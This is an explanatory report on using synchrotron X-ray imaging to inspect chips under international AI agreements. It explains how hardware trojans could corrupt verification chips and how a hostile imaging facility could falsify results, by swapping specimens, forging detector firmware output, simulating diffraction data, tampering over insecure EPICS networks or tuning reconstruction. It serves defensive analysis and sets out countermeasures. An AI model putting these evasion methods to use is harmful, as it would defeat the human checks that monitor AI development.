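# Trusting the X-ray facility when rival states inspect each other's chips

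## Why would rival states need an X-ray facility they both trust?

X-ray imaging can show a microchip's wiring and transistors in three dimensions, so an engineer can compare the manufactured chip with its design. Chip companies can use this to find defects. It may also be useful in arms control. If states agreed to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence (AI), they would have to check on one another, and several published schemes would use chips for part of that checking. A state that depends on a rival's chip for this has good reason to want to inspect the chip's internal structure.

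The sharpest images of this kind come from synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators whose circulating electrons give off very bright X-rays. Few synchrotrons are good enough, and most of those are national facilities. A state with doubts about a rival's chip could end up relying on a laboratory that the rival or one of its allies controls.

### Why a rival's chip is hard to trust

A verification chip monitors or reports on computation under an agreement. One worked-out example is the "guarantee processor" in a scheme called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out a design that puts each AI accelerator (a high-performance chip that trains or runs AI models) in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor. All traffic to and from the accelerator passes through that processor, which can read it, encrypt it and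 sign statements about it. An inspector abroad could then check a signed statement without seeing the owner's code.

A state can trust the statement only if it can trust the chip that signs it. Suppose state A designs and makes the processors in its own data centres, and state B relies on what they report. A could add a circuit that, on a secret signal, makes the processor sign something false. Engineers call this a hardware trojan, meaning circuitry added or altered to make a chip do something its declared design does not. If B's accelerators depend on A's processors, a trojan might also leak B's data or switch off B's machines. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one bloc could plant flaws in a guarantee processor and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips.

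Ordinary testing provides limited assurance because a trojan can stay inactive until it is triggered. Publishing the design isn't enough either. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a chip could contain a sound open-source security module as a decoy that doesn't secure the rest of the chip. They also note that hardware security researchers often distrust only the company that manufactures or assembles a chip. Between rival states, the designer, the factory, the data centre operator and the user may all be working for the same government. If so, someone from the other side has to examine the chip itself.

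### Who has proposed imaging chips

Aarne and Petrie give the fullest account of how this might work. They would take a small random sample of the finished devices, one in a thousand for example, feed them unusual inputs, try to set off the mechanism that disables them after tampering, and image the chip in great detail to see whether it matches the expected design. Since thorough imaging is expensive, they would accept doing it on only part of the sample. A sample this small has a fair chance of catching an attacker only if the attacker has altered many chips. An international body staffed or monitored by member states could run the oversight, each key member state could do the work independently, or the two arrangements could run side by side.

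A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders could analyse it and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips implement them. They suggest using a small group of experts from each country, working under strong information security so that the designs do not leak.

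Neither Aarne and Petrie nor Scher and Thiergart name an imaging method for this step. Baker and colleagues describe delayering rather than X-ray imaging. A technician strips the chip one layer at a time and photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope. They also ask separately whether the manufactured layout matches the layout the maker declared, whether that layout corresponds to the declared circuit, and whether the declared circuit is free of backdoors. An image of the chip, however good, bears directly only on the first question.

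Going from these proposals to a synchrotron is therefore an inference. The main reason to make it is that delayering destroys the specimen. If the inspected state (the one whose chip is being examined) disputes the inspecting state's findings, nobody can re-examine the specimen. X-rays don't destroy it, at least in principle, so a second laboratory can repeat the measurement.

All of these proposals are the work of researchers, and none is government policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is likewise only a researchers' draft treaty, with an article on verifying how chips are used. According to the draft, reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips themselves and in-person inspectors. Imaging would presumably play an indirect role, as a way of establishing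 trust in the on-chip mechanisms. Nothing in these proposals suggests that any agreement provides for chip imaging or that official talks have taken it up. Whether officials have discussed it in private remains an open question.

### How a scan works

In *The Naked Chip* (2022), Anthony Levi and Gabriel Aeppli describe their own work scanning chips with X-rays. Levi works on semiconductors at the University of Southern California, and Aeppli works with X-rays at the Paul Scherrer Institute, which runs a synchrotron near Zurich called the Swiss Light Source. For their first experiment, the team bought an Intel Pentium processor in a local shop for about $50 and removed its packaging.

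The X-rays at the Swiss Light Source penetrate only about 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of chip, and a chip lying edge-on to the beam is thousands of micrometres thick. The team therefore cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of the chip and mounted it on a rotating stage.

The stage stood at a beamline, an experimental station at a synchrotron with its own optics, sample stage and detector. The beam there is coherent, meaning that its waves travel in step, like those from a laser pointer. As the X-rays pass through the chip's copper wiring, they scatter and interfere, leaving a pattern of light and dark on a detector about seven metres away. This diffraction pattern does not look like a circuit. The team moved the beam across the cylinder in overlapping spots, each two micrometres wide, and stored a pattern for every spot, then turned the cylinder slightly and repeated the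 scan.

The method, called ptychography, uses a computer in place of a lens. No available X-ray lens can focus finely enough to resolve such small structures, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Because neighbouring spots overlap, each part of the chip contributes to several patterns, and an algorithm can search for the one structure that fits them all. The patterns and the recorded sample positions are the raw data, and the computation that turns them into a three-dimensional image is the reconstruction.

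Turning X-ray measurements into an image of a chip takes a great deal of computation. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes a data set from the Swiss Light Source with 2,000 scans of a chip and 200 beam positions in each, or 400,000 diffraction patterns. The standard software ran 1,000 rounds of refinement on every scan before the results could be combined into a volume. Even then, the image was ambiguous in places. In this set-up the beam crosses the chip at a slant, so the data lack a whole cone of directions, and features along the chip's depth are reconstructed least reliably. Unlike a photograph, the final image is inferred, and it shows the structure that best explains the measurements, which is usually the true one.

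The last step is to compare the image with the reference design, the layout that the maker has declared. Levi and Aeppli tried this on a later chip. They planted a small flaw in the design file for the wiring layer closest to the silicon, compared the file with the reconstruction, and found the mismatch immediately obvious. The result is encouraging but modest, because they were looking for a single flaw that they had planted themselves and that nobody had tried to hide. A trojan that a state had taken pains to disguise would be much harder to find.

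### How sharp, and on how much chip

Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail an image can separate. The Intel images, published in 2017, had a resolution of 14.6 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), according to *An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020). They showed the copper wiring and even the roughness of its surface. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that this resolution was too coarse to show the transistors in a modern chip.

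For several years the Swiss team could improve the resolution by only another nanometre or two, because the beam wobbled slightly during each exposure and smeared the pattern. The researchers fitted a faster detector, took many short exposures at every point, and wrote an algorithm that calculates the beam's position in each exposure and adds up only the exposures that match. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, and its abstract describes a study of the chip's design and manufacture down to individual transistors. But the specimen was less than five micrometres across, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair.

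Laboratories without a synchrotron are well behind in resolution. An X-ray microscope at this scale needs a very small spot and a great many X-rays at once, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Compact instruments have still improved. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (2022) reports imaging 160-nanometre features in six layers of a chip with a modified electron microscope, and *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a resolution of roughly 80 nanometres for a newer laboratory system. The synchrotron record is about twenty times finer than that. Ptychography in particular depends on the coherent part of the beam, so its practitioners want brighter synchrotron rings.

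### Can anyone image a whole chip?

The most direct objection to the idea comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They write that no non-destructive technique is known for imaging the tens of billions of transistors, across dozens of layers, in a leading-edge chip. Destructive techniques exist, but a state cannot use a chip after taking it apart. The report appears to contradict the Swiss researchers, who call their method non-destructive.

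When the physicists say "non-destructive", they mean that the X-rays do not consume the specimen. But the specimen may be a splinter cut from a chip with an ion beam, and that chip will not run again. A later version of the method, laminography, avoids the cutting. The experimenters tilt the chip so that the beam crosses it at a slant, then rotate it and shift it sideways to image a larger area. They used this method to image a more advanced chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. However, the trade site HEXUS reports that the chip must first be polished down to a thickness of 20 micrometres, and its owner would be unlikely to want to put it back into a server after that.

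Time is the larger obstacle. Levi and Aeppli report that a coarse, 500-nanometre scan of a square 0.3 millimetres on a side took 30 hours, and a 19-nanometre scan of an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours. At the finer scan's rate, a chip of one square centimetre would need about 62,500 scans and more than 400 years of beam time. Their article opens by claiming that the technique can map the whole wiring of the most advanced processors in "more than a day". On their own figures, that greatly understates the time needed for an image sharp enough to trust.

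Brighter sources will help. *SLS-2*, a 2018 paper on the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, predicted about 40 times more coherent X-rays of the relevant kind, and Levi and Aeppli hope that new rings and optics will one day raise the flux 10,000-fold. If scan times fell in proportion, the 400 years would become about eleven years with the upgrade and a little over two weeks with the 10,000-fold increase. That assumption is generous, because detectors and sample stages would have to keep pace. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), who hold the record, list intact chips among the things X-rays can image, but they say that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection (*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*).

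The Oxford objection holds for imaging a complete leading-edge accelerator down to its transistors, but it has less force against the proposals to image samples. Inspectors who draw a random sample can accept losing it. They also may not need to image the whole chip, and Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. Imaging one square millimetre at the old rate would take more than four years, but a fortyfold gain in speed would cut that to about six weeks, which is perhaps short enough for an inspection regime. Harack and colleagues themselves exempt simple chips, since people can already reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. A deliberately simple verification chip would be slower than the best hardware but far easier to examine.

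The other half of their argument still applies with better microscopes. There is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so dozens of clean samples are little evidence that the next chip off the line is clean. They think inspecting finished chips cannot protect a system if one doctored chip is enough to break into it. Aarne and Petrie concede that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, and they treat imaging as one of several safeguards, alongside cameras in the factory and random assignment of chips to customers.

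### What each side wants from the image

The inspecting state needs to know that the image shows the chip it selected, that any trojan would have appeared in it, and that nobody has edited the data. It benefits from finer resolution and from seeing more of the raw data itself.

The inspected state wants to keep its chip design secret, and each improvement in the microscope makes that harder. When the Swiss and Californian team scanned pieces from other companies' chips, the details, like fingerprints, revealed much about how each chip had been made. Levi has said that a few upgrades would allow laboratories to offer non-destructive reverse engineering of chips as a service. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) reports this as good news, but a government with a leading chip industry might not welcome it. Harack and colleagues describe the design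 and manufacture of such chips as closely guarded corporate and state secrets, and expect firms and their home states to strongly resist any verification that exposes these secrets.

The secrecy problem may be smaller for some chips. If the guarantee processor has an open design, its layout is already public, although the image would still reveal something about the factory's methods. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips. Neither point would do much to reassure a state that believes its own secrets are intact.

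The beamline's operators handle the specimen, record the raw data and usually help compute the image. They could therefore hide a trojan from the inspecting state or invent one, and they could also keep a copy of the inspected state's chip.

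## How could the facility produce a false result before any image is computed?

Even flawless software will produce a misleading image if the data it receives is misleading. The staff of an X-ray facility could scan a different chip from the one the inspectors chose, scan the right chip in the wrong place, blur the picture on purpose, or replace the diffraction patterns. There is no known case of anyone doing this to a chip at a synchrotron, so anyone assessing the danger has to reason mainly from how the instruments work, and partly from cases of forged X-ray results in a related science.

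A facility controlled by the inspected state might pass a bad chip, and one controlled by the inspecting state might report that a clean chip is bad, perhaps to give its government a pretext for leaving the agreement. An accusation is easier to test, because the accuser has to identify specific circuitry and its location, and the accused government will demand another look at the specimen and at more chips from the batch. A false pass is probably the greater danger because it gives nobody a reason to look again.

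### Swapping the specimen

A chip is recognisable on arrival by the markings on its package. By the time it reaches the beam, it may be a tiny cylinder like the one Levi and Aeppli's team cut, and nobody can tell by eye which chip it came from. The people who unpack the chip, the technicians who cut or polish it, and anyone with a key to the store could all swap it for another.

The simplest fraud is for the staff to scan a clean chip of the same model in place of the inspected one. Good data offer no defence, because the scan is authentic in every respect except the label. The inspected state also has plenty of clean chips. Using a swap to make a false accusation is harder, because it requires a chip with extra circuitry, which only a chip factory can make. A different revision of the same product might work instead, since its wiring would also differ from the reference design. Careless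 or deliberate damage during cutting could also look like an alteration.

A swapped specimen might still leave a trace. Levi and Aeppli could see imperfections in the metal connections between layers. Such flaws presumably differ from one chip to the next, so a second scan could show whether a laboratory had the same piece. It could not show that the piece came from the chip the inspectors selected. For that, people from both sides would have to stay with the chip from the breaking of the seal until the specimen is on the stage, and keep the rest of the chip under joint seal so that the piece can be matched to the hole it left. (Sending a specimen on to a second facility adds further custody problems.)

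Cutting the chip less would also help, because a whole chip is harder to swap unnoticed than a small piece of one. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* describes a slanted-beam instrument at Argonne National Laboratory's upgraded synchrotron near Chicago and demonstrates it on a chip. The same team had earlier shown, at another Argonne beamline, that scanning a large sample region by region and stitching the results together reduces the need to cut it.

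### Scanning the wrong place, or scanning it badly

Once the specimen is on the stage, the beamline scientists and the engineers who maintain the controls decide where the beam falls. A diffraction pattern is useful only with the position at which the detector recorded it. In a typical instrument, described in *High-resolution three-dimensional imaging of topological textures in single-diamond networks* (2023), laser interferometers measure the sample's position relative to the optics, and a feedback loop corrects it during the scan. An operator could scan one region and file the data under the coordinates of another. Chips contain long stretches of repeated circuitry, such as memory, so a clean region nearby might look just like the one the inspectors had asked for.

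Software can check the position log against the diffraction data. Because neighbouring spots overlap, it can work out from the patterns alone how far the stage moved between them. *LamNI*, a description of the Swiss instrument for scanning flat chips, reports this test on an integrated circuit. The positions from the interferometers and those refined from the diffraction data differed by a standard deviation of 4 nanometres, in an image with 13-nanometre pixels. Clumsy edits to the log would therefore be detectable. But the calculation recovers only the distances between spots, so it would not detect an operator moving the whole scan to a neighbouring region.

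A wide, coarse scan that includes landmarks such as the chip's edge would help close that gap, provided the inspecting state then picks the spot for the fine scan. Levi and Aeppli already recommend zooming in on an area of interest, to save time.

The position record also includes timing. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) kept the sample moving continuously at Diamond, the British synchrotron, and recorded up to 9,000 patterns a second. An inspector in the room could not follow that by eye, so both sides would have to examine the signals that match each pattern to a position.

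The operators also choose the exposure, the number of viewing angles and the focus, and the accelerator's control room affects the beam itself. An operator who wants to pass a bad chip can blur the image enough to hide the trojan instead of editing it out, and a poor scan always has an innocent explanation. Levi and Aeppli mention that too much X-ray exposure can deform a chip. A hostile operator could deliberately overexpose a chip to create a mismatch with the reference design, or to spoil the specimen before anyone else can scan it.

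The usual check on blur is to measure the resolution the scan achieved. *First ptychographic X-ray computed tomography experiment on the NanoMAX beamline* did this by splitting the data into halves, reconstructing a volume from each and comparing the two at finer and finer detail. This is easy to do, but it misses any error common to both halves. Imaging a test object of known shape gives better evidence. *Correlative Nanoscale 3D Imaging of Structure and Composition in Extended Objects* used a Siemens star, a wheel of spokes that narrow towards the centre, at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, and could separate features 135 nanometres wide. A leading-edge chip would need a test pattern roughly ten times finer. The two states could also agree on a minimum resolution in advance and treat any scan that misses it as inconclusive, so that a chip cannot pass because its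 scan was blurred.

### False readings from the detector

The detector counts the X-rays that reach each pixel, and its firmware, the software built into the device, turns the counts into patterns. The manufacturer, the facility's detector specialists and whoever installs updates all have access to that firmware. Someone with this access could falsify the patterns to remove a trojan from the data or add one, and the patterns would still look genuine in every later check.

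Forged detector data would leave only slight traces. Real detectors have defective pixels and other quirks, and a forger who left them out might be caught. A stronger remedy is for the inspecting state to bring its own detector, or for experts from both sides to examine one and seal it. Going to another facility might not avoid bad firmware, since the chip scans at Argonne and in Switzerland both used detectors from the same family, Eiger.

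Facilities also discard data for ordinary reasons. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scan of a 16-nanometre chip at Argonne with a detector of about 500,000 pixels. The team processed patterns only 256 pixels on a side, about 65,000 pixels each, and shrank these by a factor of two to speed up the computation. The finest details of a chip scatter X-rays at the widest angles, so a tight crop can remove small features even if nobody alters the remaining data. Inspectors should ask for the full patterns.

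Commands and readings travel between the stage, the detector and the control room over a network. Many accelerators handle this traffic with a shared toolkit called EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System. Its older protocol has no encryption or signatures. Johnson (2025) wrote in *TLS/SSL protocols for EPICS*, a message to the toolkit's mailing list, that it probably never will have them. An intruder on the network could therefore change a setting or a reading without breaking any cryptography.

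A secure version of the newer protocol was in development at that time but had not been released. McIntyre, in *Cyber Secure Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System*, describes how it encrypts traffic and uses certificates to verify who is connecting. According to the EPICS Collaboration Meeting's *EPICS Cybersecurity Update* (2025), developers were testing it at four laboratories in the United States and Britain. It is a real improvement against outsiders but does much less against the facility's own staff, who would hold valid certificates.

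The finished data set is then stored on disks that system administrators can read and overwrite. Someone could edit it, delete inconvenient parts or substitute another scan. Access logs and backups might reveal the change, but the same administrators usually manage those too.

### How much do overlapping scans protect the data?

Ptychography collects far more data than it needs to describe the chip, which makes some kinds of tampering hard. In the Argonne scan, the team viewed the chip from 349 angles and recorded about 60,000 patterns at each, or 21 million in all. The final image divided a volume of 25.1 by 93.2 by 3.92 micrometres into about 3.3 billion cubes, or voxels, each 14 nanometres wide. The software had to find the density of each voxel.

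| What counts as a reading | Readings | Readings per voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel of the detector | 10 trillion | about 3,100 |
| The 256 × 256 pixels of each pattern | 1.4 trillion | about 410 |
| The same patterns after shrinking to 128 × 128 | 340 billion | about 100 |

The last row is the fairest because it counts the numbers that went into the reconstruction. However, a neural network trained on similar chip images doubled the sharpness of the two-dimensional views before the team combined them, which implies that the measurements alone supported voxels of about 28 nanometres. At that size, the scan would have only 420 million voxels, with about 800 readings each. The Swiss scan in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* is in the same range, at roughly 540 readings per voxel.

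Neighbouring spots at Argonne overlapped by 95 per cent, so each pattern largely repeats the one before it, with fresh noise. This repetition makes the data hard to doctor. A single wire affects every pattern whose spot touched it, at each of the 349 angles. The patterns record how waves from the wire interfere with waves from everything around it, so a forger cannot simply subtract the wire. If they change only some of the patterns, no single structure will fit the whole set, and the misfit will be worst around the edit. A very small edit might disappear in the noise, but there seems to be no published measurement of how small it would have to be.

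Data simulated from scratch are another matter. The reconstruction relies on an equation that predicts the pattern for any given chip:

I(q) = Σₘ |F[ψₘ](q)|²

Here I(q) is the brightness at point q on the detector, ψₘ is the wave as it leaves the chip, and F is the Fourier transform, which describes how the wave spreads out on its way to the detector. The equation includes a sum because the beam was not perfectly coherent, so Kang and colleagues treated it as 12 separate components. If a forger used the same equation to generate patterns from a clean design, the reconstruction software would find that design and report an excellent match. The surplus of readings would not expose the forgery, because they would all be consistent with the same imaginary chip. A forger could also start from a design containing a trojan to make a clean chip look compromised.

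This may be practical. Kang and colleagues propose simulating the passage of X-rays through a specimen when there are too few real chips to train a neural network on, and they cite earlier work that did so with visible light. Their timings suggest that computing power would not be much of a barrier. The software went through the Argonne data 600 times in 362 hours on eight graphics processors, predicting every pattern on each pass, so one pass took about 36 minutes. Patterns of the original size might take four times as long, or about 2.4 hours, which is still far less than the 12.5 hours of the actual scan.

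The estimate is rough, and it leaves out the hard part, which is making the simulation look real. Real data show photon noise, beam drift and detector defects. A dataset that fits the equation too well would be suspicious, and inspectors who had recorded their own data at the same beamline would know what to expect. Still, a state laboratory that had operated the instrument for years would be well placed to imitate its faults.

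Crystallographers, who use X-ray diffraction to locate the atoms in a crystal, have dealt with forged results for years. Harrison, Simpson and Weil (2009) announced in an editorial in *Acta Crystallographica Section E* that at least 70 published structures were false. The forgers had taken genuine data from a known crystal and swapped one metal for another in the description of the structure. In the most blatant cases, according to *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts*, they used the same measurements for more than one compound. A crystallographer noticed unusual distances between atoms and bonds that behaved oddly while testing the journal's checking programs on back issues. More recently, Singh Chawla (2023), in *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures*, reports that a leading database flagged 992 structures from papers linked to a paper mill and had retracted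 209 of them by April 2023.

These cases show that automatic checks catch fraud that human reviewers miss, but they are less reassuring about chips. The crystallographers' checks worked because the data came from a different structure than the one described. If a facility scanned a clean chip and labelled it as the suspect one, the data and the image would agree. The forgers were also academics padding their publication lists, and we know only about the cases that were caught. Comparing data sets would at least expose a facility that passed off one scan as two, since the random noise in two real scans is never identical.

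### Tests the operators cannot prepare for

Since consistency checks cannot expose a good simulation, the inspecting state has to add something to the scan that the facility doesn't know in advance. The measures below are inferences from how the instruments work. None seems to be routine at a light source, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

The two sides could wait until the specimen is on the stage before choosing the region, the starting angle, the order of the views and the path of the beam. Each side would contribute a random number, so that neither controls the choice, and the beamline staff would supply a list of settings that are safe for the equipment. This would prevent the facility from using a recording made the week before, but it would not stop a facility that could simulate patterns while the scan was running. The timings from Argonne suggest that such a facility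 is conceivable.

The inspecting state can make faking harder by bringing a test object whose structure it keeps secret. The facility can't simulate data for an object it doesn't know, so it has to measure it. But staff who recognise a separate test object can scan it honestly and cheat on the real specimens. Test objects would therefore need to look like the specimens, which is difficult when the rival makes the chips. The inspecting state could instead fix a small random pattern to the specimen itself just before the scan, so that the beam passes through both. All data recorded from that region would then depend on both the secret pattern and the chip's structure.

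If the facility cannot tell tests from ordinary specimens, and half the specimens are tests with planted alterations, then a facility that blindly picks one specimen to report clean has an even chance of picking a test. One that reports every specimen clean will certainly fail a test. To protect the inspected state from false accusations as well, a third party could mix in specimens it knows to be clean and keep their descriptions in a sealed envelope. A facility that makes false accusations would then risk accusing one of those specimens.

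All this fails if the facility can see the data before deciding what to change. A state that had planted a trojan would recognise it in the scan, distinguish it from the inspectors' test alterations and remove only the trojan. A commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a data set, can prevent that. A device next to the detector would compute a fingerprint of the patterns as they were recorded and send it to both governments at once. Changing even one reading later would produce a different fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the chip, so the inspected state has little reason to object to it.

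A separate commitment for each viewing angle would be much stronger than a single commitment at the end of the night. It would also be feasible, since each of the 349 angles at Argonne took 129 seconds. With fewer angles and a neural network, Kang and colleagues could scan and reconstruct a strip of the chip in 38 minutes, so a dishonest operator who had until the end of the night to commit would have plenty of time to look at the image and then edit the data.

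A commitment shows only that the data have not changed since the detector produced them. If the firmware is false or the specimen is the wrong one, the fingerprint will still match, but the data will have been wrong from the start. Inspectors therefore have to be present for what cryptography cannot check: the cutting, the mounting, the seals on the detector and the cable to the device that computes the fingerprints. They would need to work in shifts, for 12 hours at Argonne and 60 hours for the fine Swiss scan that Levi and Aeppli describe. They would also need permission to touch the equipment, because an inspector who only watches a screen sees whatever the facility chooses to display.

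### Break-ins from outside

An outsider who got into the facility's computers could falsify a result without the operators' knowledge. Attackers have broken into computers at such facilities, although in the documented cases they had other goals.

The best-known case is the ransomware attack on Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, which runs the BESSY II synchrotron, on the night of 14 to 15 June 2023. An administrator described it to HIFIS (2024), the shared computing service of Germany's Helmholtz research centres. Campus security called him at six in the morning because some systems were down, and a colleague found that something had been encrypting files for hours. At about seven they had their internet connection cut, which stopped the ransomware from spreading. They then spent half a day shutting everything down, because a synchrotron has to be switched off carefully.

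The attack did not stop all work at the centre. Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin (2023) reported that it had stopped BESSY II as a precaution and that the ring was producing light again on 3 July. Germany's national metrology institute, which has its own experimental stations there on a separate network, could resume work immediately. A smaller ring that the centre operates for the institute never stopped. Proton therapy for eye tumours, which also runs on its own network, continued as well.

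The centre's own beamlines fared much worse. Its *timeline since the cyber attack on 15 June 2023* shows 20 per cent of beamlines operating about 20 weeks later and 60 per cent by April 2024. Reconnecting all the stations to the network took thirteen months, according to *All BESSY II instruments reconnected to the network* (2024). In the centre's magazine, *lichtblick* (Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, 2024), the head of IT traced the attack to a spoofed email with a link to a fake website. He could only guess at the motive, but had the impression that the attackers wanted to sabotage the research. Birke (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the HZB security incident*, calls it a ransomware attack and says that the centre rebuilt its entire network.

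A similar attack hit ELI Beamlines, a laser facility near Prague, on 28 March 2023. Ploetzeneder, in *Cyber Attack in ELI Beamlines*, reports that the intruders used an employee's credentials and encrypted about 350 servers and workstations. The facility permanently lost some designs and simulations. The equipment that runs the lasers was not directly harmed because it was on a separate part of the network, and investigators found no evidence of stolen data. Of 21 antivirus programs, 19 failed to detect the attack. In January 2024, security managers from the main European light and neutron sources met at the French synchrotron SOLEIL to share their experience of cybersecurity, according to SOLEIL's *Photon and Neutron Communities Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024).

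Neither facility has reported that anyone altered measurements. Ransomware attackers want the victim to notice, whereas someone falsifying a chip scan would want to go unnoticed. The incidents are better evidence that intruders can gain access than that they forge data. But Ploetzeneder notes that intruders often get in months before they attack, and they could use that time to study the instrument. BESSY II would be an unlikely place to send a chip, since it specialises in softer X-rays than the chip scans used.

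Both cases suggest that a beamline used for inspections should have its own isolated network. But Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, like other centres, wants more automation and remote access for its users. Isolation also would not protect against the facility's owner. The possibility of a break-in would complicate any dispute over a false result. The government whose laboratory issued the result could blame hackers, and a third country that wanted the agreement to fail might actually be responsible.

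## Does open reconstruction code make the image trustworthy?

Even if the raw data are genuine and both governments hold copies with matching fingerprints, someone still has to compute the chip's image from the data, and that involves many choices that could hide a circuit or create a false one. If the code is open, both sides can examine those choices and repeat the calculation on their own machines, so neither has to trust the facility's computers. This works well for methods that stay close to the measurements, but less well for neural networks trained on ordinary circuits, which can get a detail wrong even when their code is public and correct.

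### From patterns to a picture

The detector records how bright the wave is at each pixel but not its phase, which is how far each part of the wave runs ahead of or behind the rest, and without the phase a computer can't work back to the chip. Reconstruction software therefore starts from a guess. It predicts the pattern for every beam position, compares the predictions with the measurements, and adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch. A common measure of the mismatch, similar to the one Kang and colleagues use in the faster version of their method, is

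Σ (√I_predicted − √I_measured)²

where I is the brightness and the sum runs over all pixels and beam positions. For each viewing angle, the result is a projection, a flat image with all of the chip's layers on top of one another, as in a medical X-ray.

An operator can affect the projection before the first round of guessing. The software uses a list called a mask to ignore defective detector pixels, and a mask that also covers good pixels near the detector's edge will remove fine detail. Stopping after too few rounds can have the same effect. Pty-chi's *API Reference*, the manual for a program from Argonne, lists many other settings, including noise models, optimisers and options for six groups of algorithms.

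Next, the software has to align the projections, because the specimen drifts slightly during the scan. It shifts them until they all fit a single rotating object. Poor alignment smears thin wires. An operator could also discard the projections from some angles, claiming they would not align, and those might be the angles that showed a trojan best.

The software then combines the projections into a volume. The Argonne team used an algorithm that projects a trial volume in each direction and corrects the volume to better match the measured projection. They could turn their flat specimen only 70.4 degrees either way, so the depth of some features remained ambiguous, and they excluded the ambiguous layers when they scored their faster method. That is reasonable in a paper about speed, but in an inspection, a state could hide something in the layers left out of the comparison.

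The last step is to compare the reconstruction with the reference design. The design file shows either wire or no wire at each point, whereas the reconstruction gives a density, so someone has to choose a threshold density above which a voxel counts as metal. A wire 7 nanometres wide would fill only half of a 14-nanometre voxel. If the threshold is a little too high, the wire disappears, and if it is too low, neighbouring wires merge. Display settings also matter when people judge the images by eye. Some images in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* cap the brightness scale at the 80th percentile, so the densest fifth of the voxels look the same.

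Honest laboratories also have to choose reconstruction settings, and two competent teams could get slightly different images from the same data. A dishonest team could therefore pass off a doctored image as an ordinary difference of this kind. The states could reduce the problem by agreeing on the settings before the scan, then rerunning the reconstruction with moderately different ones. A real wire should still appear after small changes, so inspectors should re-examine any feature that appears at only one threshold.

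### When a neural network fills in detail

In the Argonne reconstruction, Kang and colleagues sharpened the projections with a neural network trained on similar chip images. The extra detail came partly from patterns of circuitry learned in training, so even the most careful choice of thresholds would not make this step safe.

These expectations are usually good, since circuits follow strict design rules. But an inspector is looking for a circuit that should not be there, and a network trained on normal chips has little reason to expect it. A simple version of Bayes' rule shows the difficulty:

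odds of an abnormal circuit after the scan = odds before the scan × how many times better it explains the data

Suppose only one in a million training examples resembled the abnormal circuit. The measurements would have to favour it by about a million to one before it became the better guess. Thousands of clear readings of a wire might provide that much evidence. Where the scan collected no useful information, both explanations fit equally well, so the guess depends only on the prior (the expectation from training). A neural network doesn't calculate this explicitly, but training pushes its output in the same direction.

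This kind of smoothing might leave a trojan made from ordinary gates visible, because each small piece of it would look normal. It is more likely to hide a thinned wire, a missing connection or an unusual shape. The worst training data would be the reference design itself, because a network that had learned the declared layout could fill a blurry region with the circuit that should be there and make a tampered chip look clean.

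The team's faster method used a second network to reconstruct the chip from only 29 angles. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this network would need retraining for significantly different structures, such as features at 45 degrees. The training and test regions did not overlap, but they came from the same specimen. The team had no design files, so it scored the network against the team's slower reconstruction, which already included the first network's output. A good score therefore meant that the two images agreed, but both could have been wrong in the same way.

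The error rate for the whole image would also barely change if a network erased a trojan. The test region contained about 600 million voxels, and a trojan half a micrometre on each side would fill about 46,000 of them. Erasing it completely would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

The laminography team took a different approach and used a network that had never seen another circuit. It starts with random weights and random noise, and the software adjusts the weights until the network's image predicts the measured projections. The quantity it minimises is

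½ Σₙ ‖Hₙx − HPF(yₙ)‖² + λ TV(x)

Here x is the image, yₙ is the n-th measured projection and Hₙ predicts that projection from the image. HPF is a filter that removes gradual changes in brightness. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring voxels, so this term favours flat areas with few edges, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

This avoids a bias towards familiar circuits, but the team still had to choose λ. They made it a hundred times larger in one range of depths than in the other. A small isolated feature has more edge for its size than a long wire, so it is more likely to disappear where λ is large. The team also concedes that sharpening the details makes the density values less accurate.

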